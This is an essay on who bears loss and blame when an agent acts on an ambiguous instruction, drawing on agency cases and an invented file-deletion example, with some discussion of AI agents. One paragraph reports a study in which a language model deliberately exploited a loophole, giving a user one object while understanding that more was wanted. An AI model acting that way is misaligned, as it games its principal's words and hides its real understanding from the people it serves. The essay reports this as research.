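# Ambiguous instructions and shared fault: what agency law, contract law and workplace practice say, and what carries over to AI agents

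## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Ambiguous instructions can cause losses when one person acts on another's behalf. The person giving the instruction means one thing, but the person carrying it out follows another sensible reading that the giver never had in mind. Agency law, contract law and employment practice all have rules on who then pays and who deserves blame. Those rules were developed for human beings. People now give the same kind of task, such as deleting files or clearing a database, to software that acts on plain-language requests, and it is not obvious how many of the rules suit that case.

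In an invented example, a manager at an accounting firm writes to an assistant, "Clear out the old client folders before Friday." The manager means the folders of clients who have left. The assistant takes "old" to mean created before 2020 and deletes those folders, including the folders of forty active clients. Restoring the active clients' folders costs the firm $50,000.

Neither of the two misused English. "Old client folders" can mean client folders that are old or the folders of former clients, and an office might have good reason to clear out either.

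### Principal, agent, instruction and authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US case law on acting for others, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal shows that it is willing for an agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. In the example, the firm is the principal, and the manager and the assistant are both its agents. An agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal has designated to give them. The firm has designated the manager to do this, so she speaks for the firm when she hands out work.

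In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for a principal. In computing, the word means a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. Such a program is usually called an AI agent. Whether the law could treat it as anyone's agent is a separate question.

An instruction is a direction from someone entitled to give it to someone with a duty to follow it. *From the Bottom Up* (Greenawalt, 1997), a study of everyday instructions to housekeepers, soldiers and athletes, adds the condition that the recipient can see, at least partly, what the instruction is for and can exercise some judgment about it. Without that capacity, there would be little point in asking whether the assistant read the message sensibly.

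Authority is the agent's power to change the principal's legal position. DeMott and Tan (2025), who describe US and English law together, include this power in their definition of agency. An agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Suppose the assistant also hires a data-destruction company to wipe some disks, and the firm has let him place such orders for years. The company may be able to hold the firm to the contract even though the manager told him last week to stop placing them.

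Actual authority covers more than the literal words of an instruction. *Agency* (2025), a chapter of an open legal casebook, describes an agent whose principal tells him to drive a package across the country. He has express authority to make the trip and implied authority to buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because the trip requires it. The assistant likewise needs no separate permission to log in to the server.

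Authority matters here even though deleting a folder does not bind the firm to a contract, because the American Law Institute also lists a duty to act only within the scope of actual authority. Whether the assistant's belief was reasonable therefore bears on whether he wronged the firm, as well as on whether he could commit it to something.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, incompleteness and disobedience

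An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Garner, who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, describes ambiguity as a failure to denote one meaning "as opposed to another, very different one". The manager's message is ambiguous because "old" can describe either the clients or the folders, and each reading picks out a different set of folders.

An instruction is vague when it has a single meaning with an unclear boundary. Suppose the manager and the assistant had both understood that the instruction was about the folder's age. The assistant would still have had to decide whether a folder from 2019 or 2022 was old. Drafters often want this kind of vagueness, and Garner mentions "prompt" and "reasonable" as words that are useful because they are broad. The original message was vague as well as ambiguous, since the assistant still had to choose a year after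 settling on age. But the choice of year was not the mistake, because a cutoff of 2015 would have spared only some of the active clients.

An instruction is incomplete when it doesn't cover the case at hand. Suppose the manager had written, "Delete the folders of clients who have left." The assistant finds a folder that holds the records of two related companies, only one of which has left. The message doesn't cover shared folders, and the manager may well have forgotten that they exist.

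A person can disobey an instruction only if it is clear. Suppose a manager writes, "Delete only the folders of clients who have left, and touch nothing else," and the assistant deletes everything from before 2020 because the server is slow and he thinks the firm hoards files. No reading of the message permits this, so he has disobeyed. He may have had a good reason, but as Greenawalt points out, whether someone complied is a separate question from whether non-compliance was justified.

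In practice the categories are harder to tell apart than these variants suggest, because the words alone do not always show which one applies. Greenawalt's example is a basketball coach whose team leads by three points with twenty-four seconds left. She says, "Don't shoot; run out the clock." A player is then left unguarded under the basket, with a shot she almost never misses. The coach may have meant no shots at all. She may have meant no shots except near-certain ones, in which case a player who shoots has departed from the words without disobeying. Or she may never have considered easy shots, in which case the instruction is incomplete. The player has about a second to decide, and she can't tell from the words which of these is true.

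Greenawalt also considers instructions that may contain a slip. A housekeeper has written orders to shop on Monday. He knows that his employer often confuses days of the week, and he puts the odds that she meant Tuesday at 55 per cent. He cannot reach her. If her intention were the only guide, he would go on Tuesday, yet Greenawalt thinks he might do better to follow the note. The employer was responsible for stating the day correctly, and she will more readily forgive an error that came from following her words than one that came from second-guessing them. Greenawalt concludes that no single test settles what counts as carrying out an instruction faithfully, be it the speaker's intention, a reasonable listener's understanding or the recipient's own best judgment. His conclusion is about informal instructions, and he expressly leaves open how far it applies in law, where courts have to announce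 a rule.

Anyone who judges the matter afterwards also knows the intended meaning, which makes the other reading look like a blunder. The same thing happens in tests of AI agents. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined a benchmark in which AI agents handle airline customers under a written policy. Seven of its fifty airline tasks depended on points where the policy allowed more than one defensible action, but the benchmark accepted only one. In one of these tasks, the policy provided for compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The AI agents treated the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the compensation. The answer key did not treat it as one, so all twelve attempts failed. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts at the seven tasks and 65 per cent of its attempts at the rest. Seven tasks is a small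 sample, and they might simply have been harder. Cao argues that difficulty alone would not explain why the strongest of the three models had by far the largest drop in success on them. If Cao is right, part of what the benchmark counted as error by the AI agent was a defect in the instructions.

### Who bears the loss, who compensates outsiders, who deserves blame

People who ask whose fault the deleted folders were are usually asking several things at once.

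One question is how the loss is divided between principal and agent. The firm has already paid the $50,000, so in practice this means whether it can recover any of it from the assistant. The answer depends on the dealings between the two of them: what the manager wrote, what the assistant could reasonably take it to mean, and whether he breached a duty to the firm.

Another question is who must compensate an outsider. Suppose one of the forty clients misses a tax deadline because her records are gone, and pays a $4,000 penalty. She never saw the message and does not care what "old" meant. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs, including careless injury) that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employee performing assigned work is within that scope, even if he misreads the assignment. He leaves it when he follows an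 independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The client must still show that an employee committed a tort, which could be the assistant's careless reading or the manager's careless writing, since both are employees. If both took reasonable care, she cannot recover on this basis and would have to rely on her contract with the firm.

The third question is which individuals deserve blame or discipline. The answer depends on what each of them knew and how much care they took. Someone who deserves blame does not necessarily have to pay for the loss.

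Each of these can involve a different party, even in a single event. Suppose the assistant was slightly careless because he did not look in the folders, many of which contained files from the same month. Suppose also that the manager was much more careless, because a similar message of hers had caused trouble the year before. The firm might then have a claim against the assistant for part of the $50,000. The client would recover her whole $4,000 from the firm, and the manager would receive the reprimand.

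If the assistant had instead known that the manager meant departed clients, and had sorted by date because it was quicker, the client's position would be almost the same, because the assistant would still have been doing the work the firm had assigned him. But nearly everything would change between the assistant and the firm, and on the question of blame.

### Not knowing and not caring

It is hard to tell which assistant one is dealing with. Criminal law has the most exact vocabulary for the difference, though misreading an office message is not normally a crime. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, sets out a common ranking of mental states, from most to least culpable: purpose to cause harm, knowledge that one will or very likely will cause it, recklessness, and negligence. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that US states have drawn on, separates the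 last two by awareness. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary slip does not count as recklessness or negligence.

An assistant who never realizes that "old" could refer to the clients is negligent at worst, but one who realizes it and deletes the folders anyway because he wants to get home is reckless. Choosing not to check does not help him either. Under the Code, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes the opposite.

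Some philosophers of criminal law would draw the line between recklessness and negligence differently. To them, a reckless person accepts the risk as worth taking, and someone who cares little enough about other people's files may show that acceptance by failing to notice the danger. A merely negligent person is dismayed to learn of the danger. This view has some intuitive force, but it requires an investigator to establish the person's attitude, which is harder to prove than whether the person was aware of the risk.

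A clear instruction makes the investigator's job easier. If the message said "only clients who have left", deleting the others is itself strong evidence that the assistant either did not read it or did not care. If the message was ambiguous, an assistant who innocently misunderstood it and one who did not care could make the same deletions, and either can say afterwards, "I thought you meant the ones from before 2020." This excuse matters because under the Code a mistake of fact is a defence whenever it rules out the mental state that the offence requires.

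Ambiguity also affects whether the risk was justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the same definitions, quotes the reporter to the *Model Penal Code* to explain that a person can create even a substantial risk without being reckless when serving a proper purpose. An assistant who honestly believed that the firm wanted every folder from before 2020 gone could have foreseen some inconvenience to active clients and assumed the firm had accepted it. We therefore need to establish how he understood the instruction before we can say whether he took an unjustified risk.

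There is evidence that people expect misunderstanding on purpose to cause less trouble than refusing openly. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked 360 US adults to rate short scenarios in which a listener complied with a request, refused it, or exploited a loophole in it. In one, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces them in the living room instead. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected the loophole to cause about 1.1 points less trouble than open refusal. The difference nearly disappeared when the conduct was immoral in itself, as when a man told to put back a stolen package does so and takes a different one. Participants were only predicting trouble, and they could tell from the story that the listener had misunderstood on purpose. A real manager usually cannot tell, so the advantage may well be larger in an office.

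With software, an experimenter can sometimes test understanding separately from conduct. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models were told to keep as many of their objects as possible while complying with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave the user exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test of whether such a user wanted one object or more than one, it answered "more than one" every time. So it did not give one object because it had misunderstood the request. The conflicting goal came from the experimenters, the models are now old, and several of the others tested did not behave this way. Still, the manager in the example has no such separate test. She can only ask the assistant what he thought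 she meant after the folders are gone, when he has every reason to say he misunderstood.

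## When a reasonable misreading counts as authorised

In agency law, if an agent honestly and reasonably misunderstands an instruction, the resulting act counts as authorised even though the principal never wanted it, and the principal normally bears the loss. At the accounting firm, this could mean that the assistant had authority to delete the forty active clients' folders.

Although an agent's authority has to come from the principal, the assistant can learn the manager's wishes only from what she writes, says and does. The American Law Institute therefore defines actual authority, in § 2.01 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

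### The test in the Restatement

Under § 2.02, reprinted in the casebook chapter *Agency*, an agent may take any action that the principal's communications designate or imply, and any action necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent's own understanding of those communications and objectives sets the limits, as long as that understanding is reasonable.

A court applying the test starts with what the agent knew. Under § 2.02, an agent who knows what the principal means by certain words must read them that way. Suppose the manager has always used "old" for clients who have left, and the assistant knows this. He can't then rely on a different reading, even if a stranger might have read her message that way. The same rule can protect an agent who departs from the words. If the manager habitually writes "delete" when she means "move to the archive", and the assistant knows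 it, he has authority to move the folders but not to delete them.

An agent who only suspects what the principal meant does not know it. The housekeeper in Greenawalt's example, who thought it 55 per cent likely that his employer had written Monday but meant Tuesday, only suspected. When an agent does not know the principal's meaning, the court considers how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have read the instruction in context.

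The words "in the agent's position" make authority depend partly on what the agent knows. An assistant who has worked at the firm for three years knows which clients are active and how the manager writes, while a temporary worker who started that morning knows neither, so the same message could authorise the temporary worker, but not the assistant, to delete a folder. Context also includes circumstances of which the agent has notice, and in law people generally have notice of facts they had reason to know as well as facts they knew. The current month's files, in folders the assistant never opened, may therefore count against him if a sensible person doing that job would have looked.

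The agent's fiduciary duty is also part of the context, so the reasonable person in the test is someone trying to serve the principal. Someone bargaining at arm's length, by contrast, may read a document in whatever way suits him, as long as the words can support that reading.

An agent's understanding of the principal's objectives is likewise reasonable if it fits what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the agency began. *Agency* illustrates this with Adam, whom Paul engages to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But suppose the seller is an enemy of Paul's from junior high school and has slipped in a clause sending any claim over the bullying Paul suffered there to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that agreement, because no reasonable person would think that the task of buying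 books included giving up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. According to *Agency*, a court reached the same result in 2018 in the case of a tax and estate-planning attorney who signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

Finally, § 2.01 requires the agent to hold the reasonable belief "at the time of taking action". An assistant who settles on the date reading on Monday, but learns on Wednesday that the manager meant departed clients, cannot rely on Monday's belief when he deletes the folders on Thursday. What he learns on Friday does not affect whether he had authority on Thursday.

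The American Law Institute extends this approach to cases where the principal revokes the agent's authority. The revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If the manager realizes on Wednesday that her message was unclear but fails to reach the assistant, her change of mind has no effect on his authority. Even the death of an individual principal ends an agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. The rule protects people who act sensibly on what they have learned so far. Since it applies even when the principal is dead, it cannot rest on what the principal wished at the moment of the act.

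The belief must also be genuine. Suppose the assistant thought the manager meant departed clients but sorted by date because it was quicker. He did not believe she wanted the active clients' folders deleted, so he had no actual authority to delete them, even if an outsider would find the date reading plausible.

Judges have treated some instructions as having more than one reasonable reading, although the phrase "as a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret" the communication could suggest that each instruction has only one.

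### An order for sugar

The leading authority is the House of Lords' 1872 decision in *Ireland v Livingston*. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm of commission agents in Mauritius asking them to buy and ship 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them get a suitable vessel. The agents could find only about 400 tons at his price, and they shipped that. Livingston refused to take it. He said he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, and that 400 tons fell outside the margin he had allowed. The agents read the letter as leaving them free to fill the order in parts as sugar became available.

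The Court of Queen's Bench decided for the agents, and the Exchequer Chamber for Livingston. The Lords took the opinions of several common-law judges and then decided for the agents. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that when an order can bear two meanings and the agent adopts one of them in good faith, the principal cannot disown the act by saying he meant the other. The misunderstanding is the principal's own fault, because he could have written a clear order. Courts that heard full argument could not agree on what the letter meant, so it was not unreasonable for merchants in Mauritius to choose one of the two meanings.

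Courts elsewhere in the common-law world took up the decision. The Singapore Court of Appeal restated its rule as a principle of agency in *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001), but refused to apply it to a bank that could easily have asked what an obviously unclear document meant.

### A loan in Colorado

The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in its first *Restatement of Agency*. Under comment a to § 383, an agent who follows a reasonable but mistaken interpretation of ambiguous instructions is not liable to the principal for doing so. This goes further than a rule about authority, because it prevents the principal from making the agent pay for the error.

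Bouck (1935) quoted that comment in deciding *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n*, a dispute that depended almost entirely on letters. Union Savings, a Wyoming lender, used a Colorado company run by B. T. Smith to find borrowers. In March 1931 Smith's company sent in May Ball's application for a $3,000 loan secured on her property. The property carried several debts that could take priority over the lender's claim. Ball still owed $345.84 for street paving and $90.86 for a storm sewer, both payable in instalments. She also had unpaid taxes, and someone had bought the property at a tax sale for $114.90. Ball could recover it only by paying that price plus penalties, interest and the taxes for the following years.

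The lender wrote to Smith that it would approve the loan if Ball paid "approximately $500.00 on City improvement taxes" and the last half of the general tax for 1930. The lender meant that the paving and sewer debts should be paid off in full, but Smith thought it meant only the instalments then due. He wrote back that he would take care of all unpaid taxes, including "all special assessments that fall due during the year 1931". He had already written much the same to the lender's agent in Denver, and the lender did not correct him after either letter.

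A flaw in the title held up the loan for six months. In September Smith wrote that there was about $550 in taxes to pay, and then that he would "pay all taxes to date". The lender sent two cheques, one for $551.60, and wrote that this sum "should pay in full the City improvement taxes" as well as the $114.90. Smith spent $421.72 on recovering the property from the tax sale, $121.73 on one paving instalment and $14.51 on one sewer instalment, a total of $557.96. Ball's loan went into default within a year. The lender foreclosed, could not recover the balance from the insolvent borrowers, and sued Smith and his company for $427.62 plus interest.

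The trial judge directed the jury to find for the lender. The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed and ordered judgment for Smith and the company. Under the rule Bouck stated, Smith was not liable if the instructions were reasonably open to two interpretations and one of them justified what he did. He did not have to show that his interpretation was the better one.

Bouck gave several grounds for finding Smith's reading reasonable. Nobody doubted Smith's honesty. Requiring a borrower to pay off assessments years before they fell due would have been unusual in Colorado. The lender had more than once let Smith's account of its instructions stand. Smith also had too little money to do what the lender said it wanted. On the figures in the application, paying off the paving and the sewer would have cost $436.70, and the tax sale took another $421.72, so he would have needed about $858, but he had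 $551.60.

Bouck called the conclusion "irresistible", which is too strong. Bouck does not mention that the two improvement debts and the tax-sale price come to exactly $551.60. The lender had evidently added up the three figures, overlooked the penalties and later taxes, and written a cheque for the total. Anyone who did the same sum in September 1931 could have seen that the lender probably wanted both debts cleared, particularly as its letter included the words "in full". Smith's best defence is that by then he had explained several times by letter what he was going to do, and nobody had objected. Without those letters, his reading would be much harder to call reasonable.

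A principal's silence also mattered in *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a High Court of Australia case. A New York paper manufacturer sold in Australasia through a Sydney firm, whose written authority required all contracts to "be submitted for approval". The firm made a supply contract in the manufacturer's name, and the buyers later sued the manufacturer for failing to perform it. The manufacturer argued that the firm could only receive offers and pass them on. The High Court, applying *Ireland v Livingston*, held that the document could also reasonably be read as letting the firm make provisional contracts, which stood unless the manufacturer gave notice that it would not perform them. If the buyers had acted on that reading and the manufacturer had not objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed.

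Silence mattered differently in the two cases. In Colorado, the lender's silence helped show what Smith could reasonably think his instructions were, and the court settled the question itself because the instructions were all in writing. In Australia, silence could itself amount to approval under one reading of the document, and the court left a jury to decide whether it had. The Australian buyers were also outside the principal-agent relationship, but they could still rely on a reasonable reading of its terms.

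### A telegram about coconut oil

An outsider had the same advantage in LawNet's *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 judgment from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, dealt with a Colombo supplier through Gordon Bonas, a 24-year-old who represented him in India. In April 1916 Bonas told Weiss that the supplier was offering 150 tons of coconut oil. Weiss cabled back, "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Alim was part of the supplier's business name. Weiss explained in a letter two days later that the Easter holidays had left the London market quiet, and that he wanted the offer renewed so that he could look for a buyer.

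Bonas was away and did not get the cable until May 1. He couldn't understand it, so he forwarded it to the supplier with the request "Telegraph me what this means". The supplier answered that Weiss presumably wanted the offer renewed. The supplier had just made a new offer of 150 tons, and Bonas accepted it at £57 10s. a ton, either slightly before this answer arrived or immediately after. Weiss cabled the next day that he did not confirm the purchase, because there were no buyers. The supplier replied that he had already bought the oil.

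Chief Justice Bertram held that Weiss was bound by the contract. Bonas had taken the cable to mean that he should accept the offer if the supplier renewed it, and Bertram thought it "very difficult to deny" that this was reasonable. Cables were short by necessity, and the reader had to fill something in. Bertram admitted that the case did not quite fit the rule in *Ireland v Livingston*, which concerned words with two meanings. Taken strictly, the cable had only one meaning, which was that Bonas should get the offer renewed. He had inferred a further instruction to accept it. Bertram acknowledged that protecting Bonas would carry the principle "a step further", but considered the step logical.

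It is quite a large step from choosing between two meanings of "old" to adding an instruction that the principal never gave. Still, § 2.02 of the modern Restatement takes a comparable step, because it covers action "designated or implied" by the principal's communications as well as acts incidental to the principal's objectives. Under the modern test, a court would probably consider whether a reasonable representative who received that cable would have thought Weiss wanted the oil bought.

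The answer is less obvious than Bertram made it sound. Bonas did not understand the cable when he received it. He asked the supplier to explain it, although the supplier wanted to sell the oil and only Weiss knew what he had meant. When Bonas reported the purchase to London, he ended his message with the word "Confirm", which suggests that he was not sure he had the power to complete it alone. Weiss and the supplier had made all their earlier contracts directly with each other.

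Bertram also found for the supplier on two other grounds, and LawNet's report shows that either would have been enough. He held that Weiss had given Bonas the appearance of authority, by describing him as "our representative" and letting him use notepaper headed with the firm's name, and that Weiss had later accepted the contract, by taking delivery of 48 tons of the oil in London and accounting for it at the contract price. The extension of *Ireland v Livingston* is therefore a weaker precedent than *Smith*, where the result depended entirely on the agent's reading.

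The court's choice of ground mattered to Bonas, though. Apparent authority protects an outsider who relies on the appearance of authority, but an agent who has only apparent authority may still have disobeyed the principal and be liable for it. An agent who acts on a reasonable reading has actual authority, so the principal is bound to the outsider and cannot complain that the agent exceeded instructions. Bertram likewise wrote that the agent can insist on the authority the words conveyed and that the other party can insist on the contract.

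### What an agent may not do with an unclear instruction

A reading is reasonable only if a loyal agent could adopt it. Suppose the accounting firm pays its assistant a bonus for every gigabyte of storage he frees. Deleting by date frees more space than deleting the folders of departed clients, so he has a personal reason to prefer the date reading. That reading could still be right, but he cannot count the bonus in its favour. A court would ask whether someone thinking only of the firm's interests would have read the message the same way. If that person would have thought first of the departed clients, the assistant's reading fails the test even though the wording allows it.

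An agent also cannot disregard what he already knows about the principal's preferences. The message in the example does not mention backups, but if the manager has previously told the assistant that she never wants client records destroyed without a copy, he cannot treat her silence as permission. Her earlier remark is part of what she has communicated to him, so he cannot reasonably ignore it when he reads a message sent months later, unless something since then suggests that she has changed her mind.

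An agent can lose the authority to carry out even a clear instruction if circumstances change after the principal gives it. Suppose the manager had written, "Delete the folders of clients who have left." On Thursday morning the assistant opens a letter from the tax authority requesting the records of one of those former clients. Nobody has withdrawn the instruction, and it covers that client's folder. But under § 3.09 of the *Restatement*, actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. The assistant should draw that conclusion about this one folder. If he deletes it anyway, he cannot defend himself by saying that he followed the message.

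Literal compliance is therefore not always enough, because the agent's duty is to the principal, and the test is what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Adam would also have been doing what he was told if he had signed the agreement to buy the gaming books, including its arbitration clause. An agent who follows the words of an instruction will usually be safe, since they are usually the best evidence of what the principal wants.

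This does not allow an agent to improve on instructions that he understands. The American Law Institute lists a separate duty to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. An assistant who thinks the firm keeps too few records cannot decide that a loyal employee would leave the departed clients' folders alone when he knows the manager has decided otherwise. Loyalty helps to settle what an unclear instruction means and may lead an agent to see that an old instruction no longer applies, but it does not entitle him to make the principal's decisions.

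### Why the principal bears the loss, and whether that rewards carelessness

Lord Chelmsford justified the rule by fault, since Livingston could have written a clear order and did not. That explains some cases better than others. The Wyoming lender had a printed application with the right figures and several letters from Smith that it could have corrected. But the accounting manager may have written a message that would have been clear in most offices, and she may not have known that anyone could sort the folders by date. It seems harsh to call that a fault, but the rule applies to her employer in the same way.

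A better reason is that someone has to bear the risk of a misunderstanding when neither side is much to blame, and it should usually be the principal. The principal chose the words, knows their purpose, and expects to benefit from the work. The agent often has to act without knowing what the principal had in mind. If agents were liable for every reasonable misreading, they would sensibly refuse to act without detailed instructions, and having an agent would be much less convenient.

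This reasoning also explains why the protection is specific to agents. In a 1983 English banking case quoted by the Singapore Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Goff said that not every contracting party could be allowed to act on an honest but mistaken reading of a document the other side had prepared. He thought an agent's position was different, because an agent who receives instructions can understandably expect to act on them. Unlike a buyer or seller, who agrees to terms in their own interest, an agent is carrying out someone else's decision.

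The obvious objection is that the rule rewards carelessness. If an agent can escape liability by showing that the words could bear the meaning he gave them, he has little reason to think hard about what the principal wanted. Even if he gave the matter no thought, he can come up with a defensible interpretation afterwards. Bonas is a good example. Elsewhere in the judgment, Bertram described negligence as characteristic of Bonas, who had earlier let an offer lapse by cabling it to London too late. Yet on Bertram's view of the telegram, Bonas had acted within his authority.

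Defenders of the rule can reply that it protects only honest and reasonable readings. An agent has no defence if they knew what the principal meant, or if a competent colleague would have found their reading silly. This reply works well when there is a record of the agent's reading from before anyone knew the outcome. Smith could show from his own letters that he had held his interpretation for months before the loan failed and had put it to the lender, but the accounting assistant has no such record.

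Part of the objection still holds. Section 2.02 measures the agent's interpretation against the one a reasonable person would have reached, but it does not expressly require the agent to have reached it with care. An assistant who happened on a defensible reading after two seconds' thought may do as well as one who chose it after ten minutes. That is fair if a more careful person would have deleted the same folders, because the haste then made no difference. But a more careful person might have noticed that the message had two meanings, and the sensible course would then have been to send the manager a one-line question before deleting anything.

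## When the agent must ask before acting

The law sometimes requires an agent to ask before acting. In English law and the systems that follow it, the main source for this duty is a remark by Lord Justice Robert Goff in the English Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). The case concerned a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who hands over specified documents. Indian buyers had agreed to buy cloves from sellers in Singapore. The buyers then heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and an Indian court ordered the bank that had issued the letter not to pay. Another bank sued in England for the money.

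Goff defended agents who simply act on their instructions, but he thought it might well be right for an agent to get the principal to clarify them first if the ambiguity was "patent on the face of the document" and time permitted. An ambiguity is patent when a careful reader would notice it from the words themselves.

Goff mentioned modern communications as a reason to expect this of an agent, so his limit is stricter for agents who can reach the principal quickly. In *Ireland v Livingston*, the agents in Mauritius would have had to send a question to Liverpool by sea and wait for the answer before buying sugar. The accounting assistant can message the manager and probably hear back before lunch.

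Goff's wording was tentative, but the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) treats the limit as part of the general law of agency. Lord Leggatt wrote that an agent who misreads an instruction honestly and reasonably is protected only if the agent also acted reasonably in relying on that reading. An assistant could therefore choose a sensible reading of "old" and still be at fault for deleting folders based on it. This partly answers the objection that a reasonable-reading rule protects people who never stopped to think.

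Judges can agree on this duty and still disagree about when it arises. Leggatt described a case from 1926 in which a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have realized the customer might have made a mistake and asked him. The House of Lords did not doubt that the bank owed a duty of care, but found that the bank had not breached it.

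The duty to ask applies when an agent is unsure what the principal means, and it does not require the agent to question a clear instruction that looks unwise. Fraudsters persuaded Mrs Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Her bank telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to hold back payments she had clearly authorised, even if it had grounds to suspect fraud. A bank must carry out a clear instruction promptly and can be liable for delay. Most employees have more freedom than a bank to query an odd request, but they too can cause trouble by holding up work they understand.

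### A payment made on the same day

The Singapore Court of Appeal applied Goff's limit in *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris*. On 21 March 1999, the Dubai branch of Credit Agricole sent Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) in Singapore a letter of credit for up to US$1,333,600. Solo Industries, a company in Sharjah, had requested it to pay Amerorient, a Singapore company. The credit was available at "180 days from the date of negotiation by deferred payment".

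That phrase combines the names of two different arrangements. Under a deferred payment credit, the seller has to wait until the due date to be paid. Under a negotiation credit, another bank may buy the seller's documents early and collect from the issuing bank on the due date. The issuing bank must then pay even if the seller committed fraud, as long as the other bank acted in good faith and didn't know about the fraud.

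On 26 March BNP told Credit Agricole that it had informed Amerorient of the credit and had added its own promise to pay. That day it bought Amerorient's documents for US$1,333,466.64. Two months later Credit Agricole discovered that Amerorient and Solo had conspired to defraud banks, and it told BNP not to pay. BNP replied that it had already paid. When payment fell due in September, Credit Agricole refused to reimburse BNP.

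The High Court decided for BNP. The judge thought the credit allowed negotiation and "deferred payment" only meant that the money was not due at once. The Singapore Court of Appeal reversed the decision, mainly because it held that this was a deferred payment credit. It also thought BNP had probably known this. BNP's own telex had described the credit as "available by def payment", and BNP had marked Amerorient's copy "non-negotiable". If BNP did know, the law's protection for an honest misreading did not apply.

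BNP argued that even if the credit was ambiguous, it had acted on a reasonable interpretation. The court answered that BNP was Credit Agricole's agent only for confirming the credit. Even if the agency went further, the court said, BNP had to bear its own loss, because the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker in its position would have asked, and BNP had acted with "undue haste". BNP had already lost on the meaning of the credit, so the court's reasoning about asking was an alternative ground, which a later court could more easily decline to follow.

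This reasoning is in some tension with *Ireland v Livingston*, where disagreement among the judges helped the agents by showing that their reading was tenable. In Singapore too, a High Court judge had adopted the agent's reading. But disagreement among capable readers may also be a sign that the agent should have noticed the problem. The Singapore result is easier to defend on practical grounds. BNP was in contact with Dubai on the day it paid and could have added a question to its telex. The credit was not due for another six months, and nothing in the judgment indicates that BNP had to pay Amerorient that day.

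BNP also relied on Credit Agricole's failure to object. The papers BNP sent to Dubai on 26 March mentioned "negotiation", and Credit Agricole replied five days later that it accepted the documents for payment in September. The court doubted that the papers gave clear notice of what BNP had done. In any case, BNP had already paid, so no reply could have affected its decision. In *European Asian Bank*, by contrast, the bank had said it wished to negotiate and waited for a reply, which contained no objection. The Colorado loan broker in *Smith* also explained his reading by letter before spending the lender's money.

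The reader of a badly drafted document does not always bear the risk. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, a note in a maritime law journal, describes an English case in which Credit Agricole acted on an unclear letter of credit issued by Muslim Commercial Bank. In the section for required documents, crosses marked four kinds. The credit also had eighteen special conditions, one of which mentioned a weight list and a certificate of origin among the papers to send by courier. Credit Agricole accepted documents that did not include those two, and Muslim Commercial Bank rejected them. The Court of Appeal held that the rejection was wrongful. A reader of a list headed "documents required" has a fairly good reason to think that it is complete.

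### Bidders who notice a problem and say nothing

US government contract law has a more developed version of the duty to ask. A government agency writes the plans and specifications, and contractors read them before they bid. If the documents contain an obvious inconsistency, a bidder that doesn't raise it in time cannot later rely on its own interpretation.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *73. Ambiguities* describes a patent ambiguity as "glaring", meaning obvious enough to put a reasonable contractor on notice. An ambiguity is latent if the contract is reasonably, but not obviously, open to more than one interpretation. Elsewhere in the law, "latent" often has a narrower meaning, an ambiguity that appears only when the words are applied to facts the reader did not know. In government contracting, a latent ambiguity can also be in the text itself, if it is hard to spot.

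*Newsom v. United States* (1982), a U.S. Court of Claims case about building work at a veterans' hospital in Iowa, is a standard statement of the test. The court first considers how obvious the ambiguity was, which Judge Smith described as placing the wording on a spectrum. The contractor's own view of how obvious it was is not decisive. The court considers whether the contractor's interpretation was reasonable only if the ambiguity was not patent (obvious). A contractor with a reasonable interpretation can therefore lose because it did not ask about a patent ambiguity.

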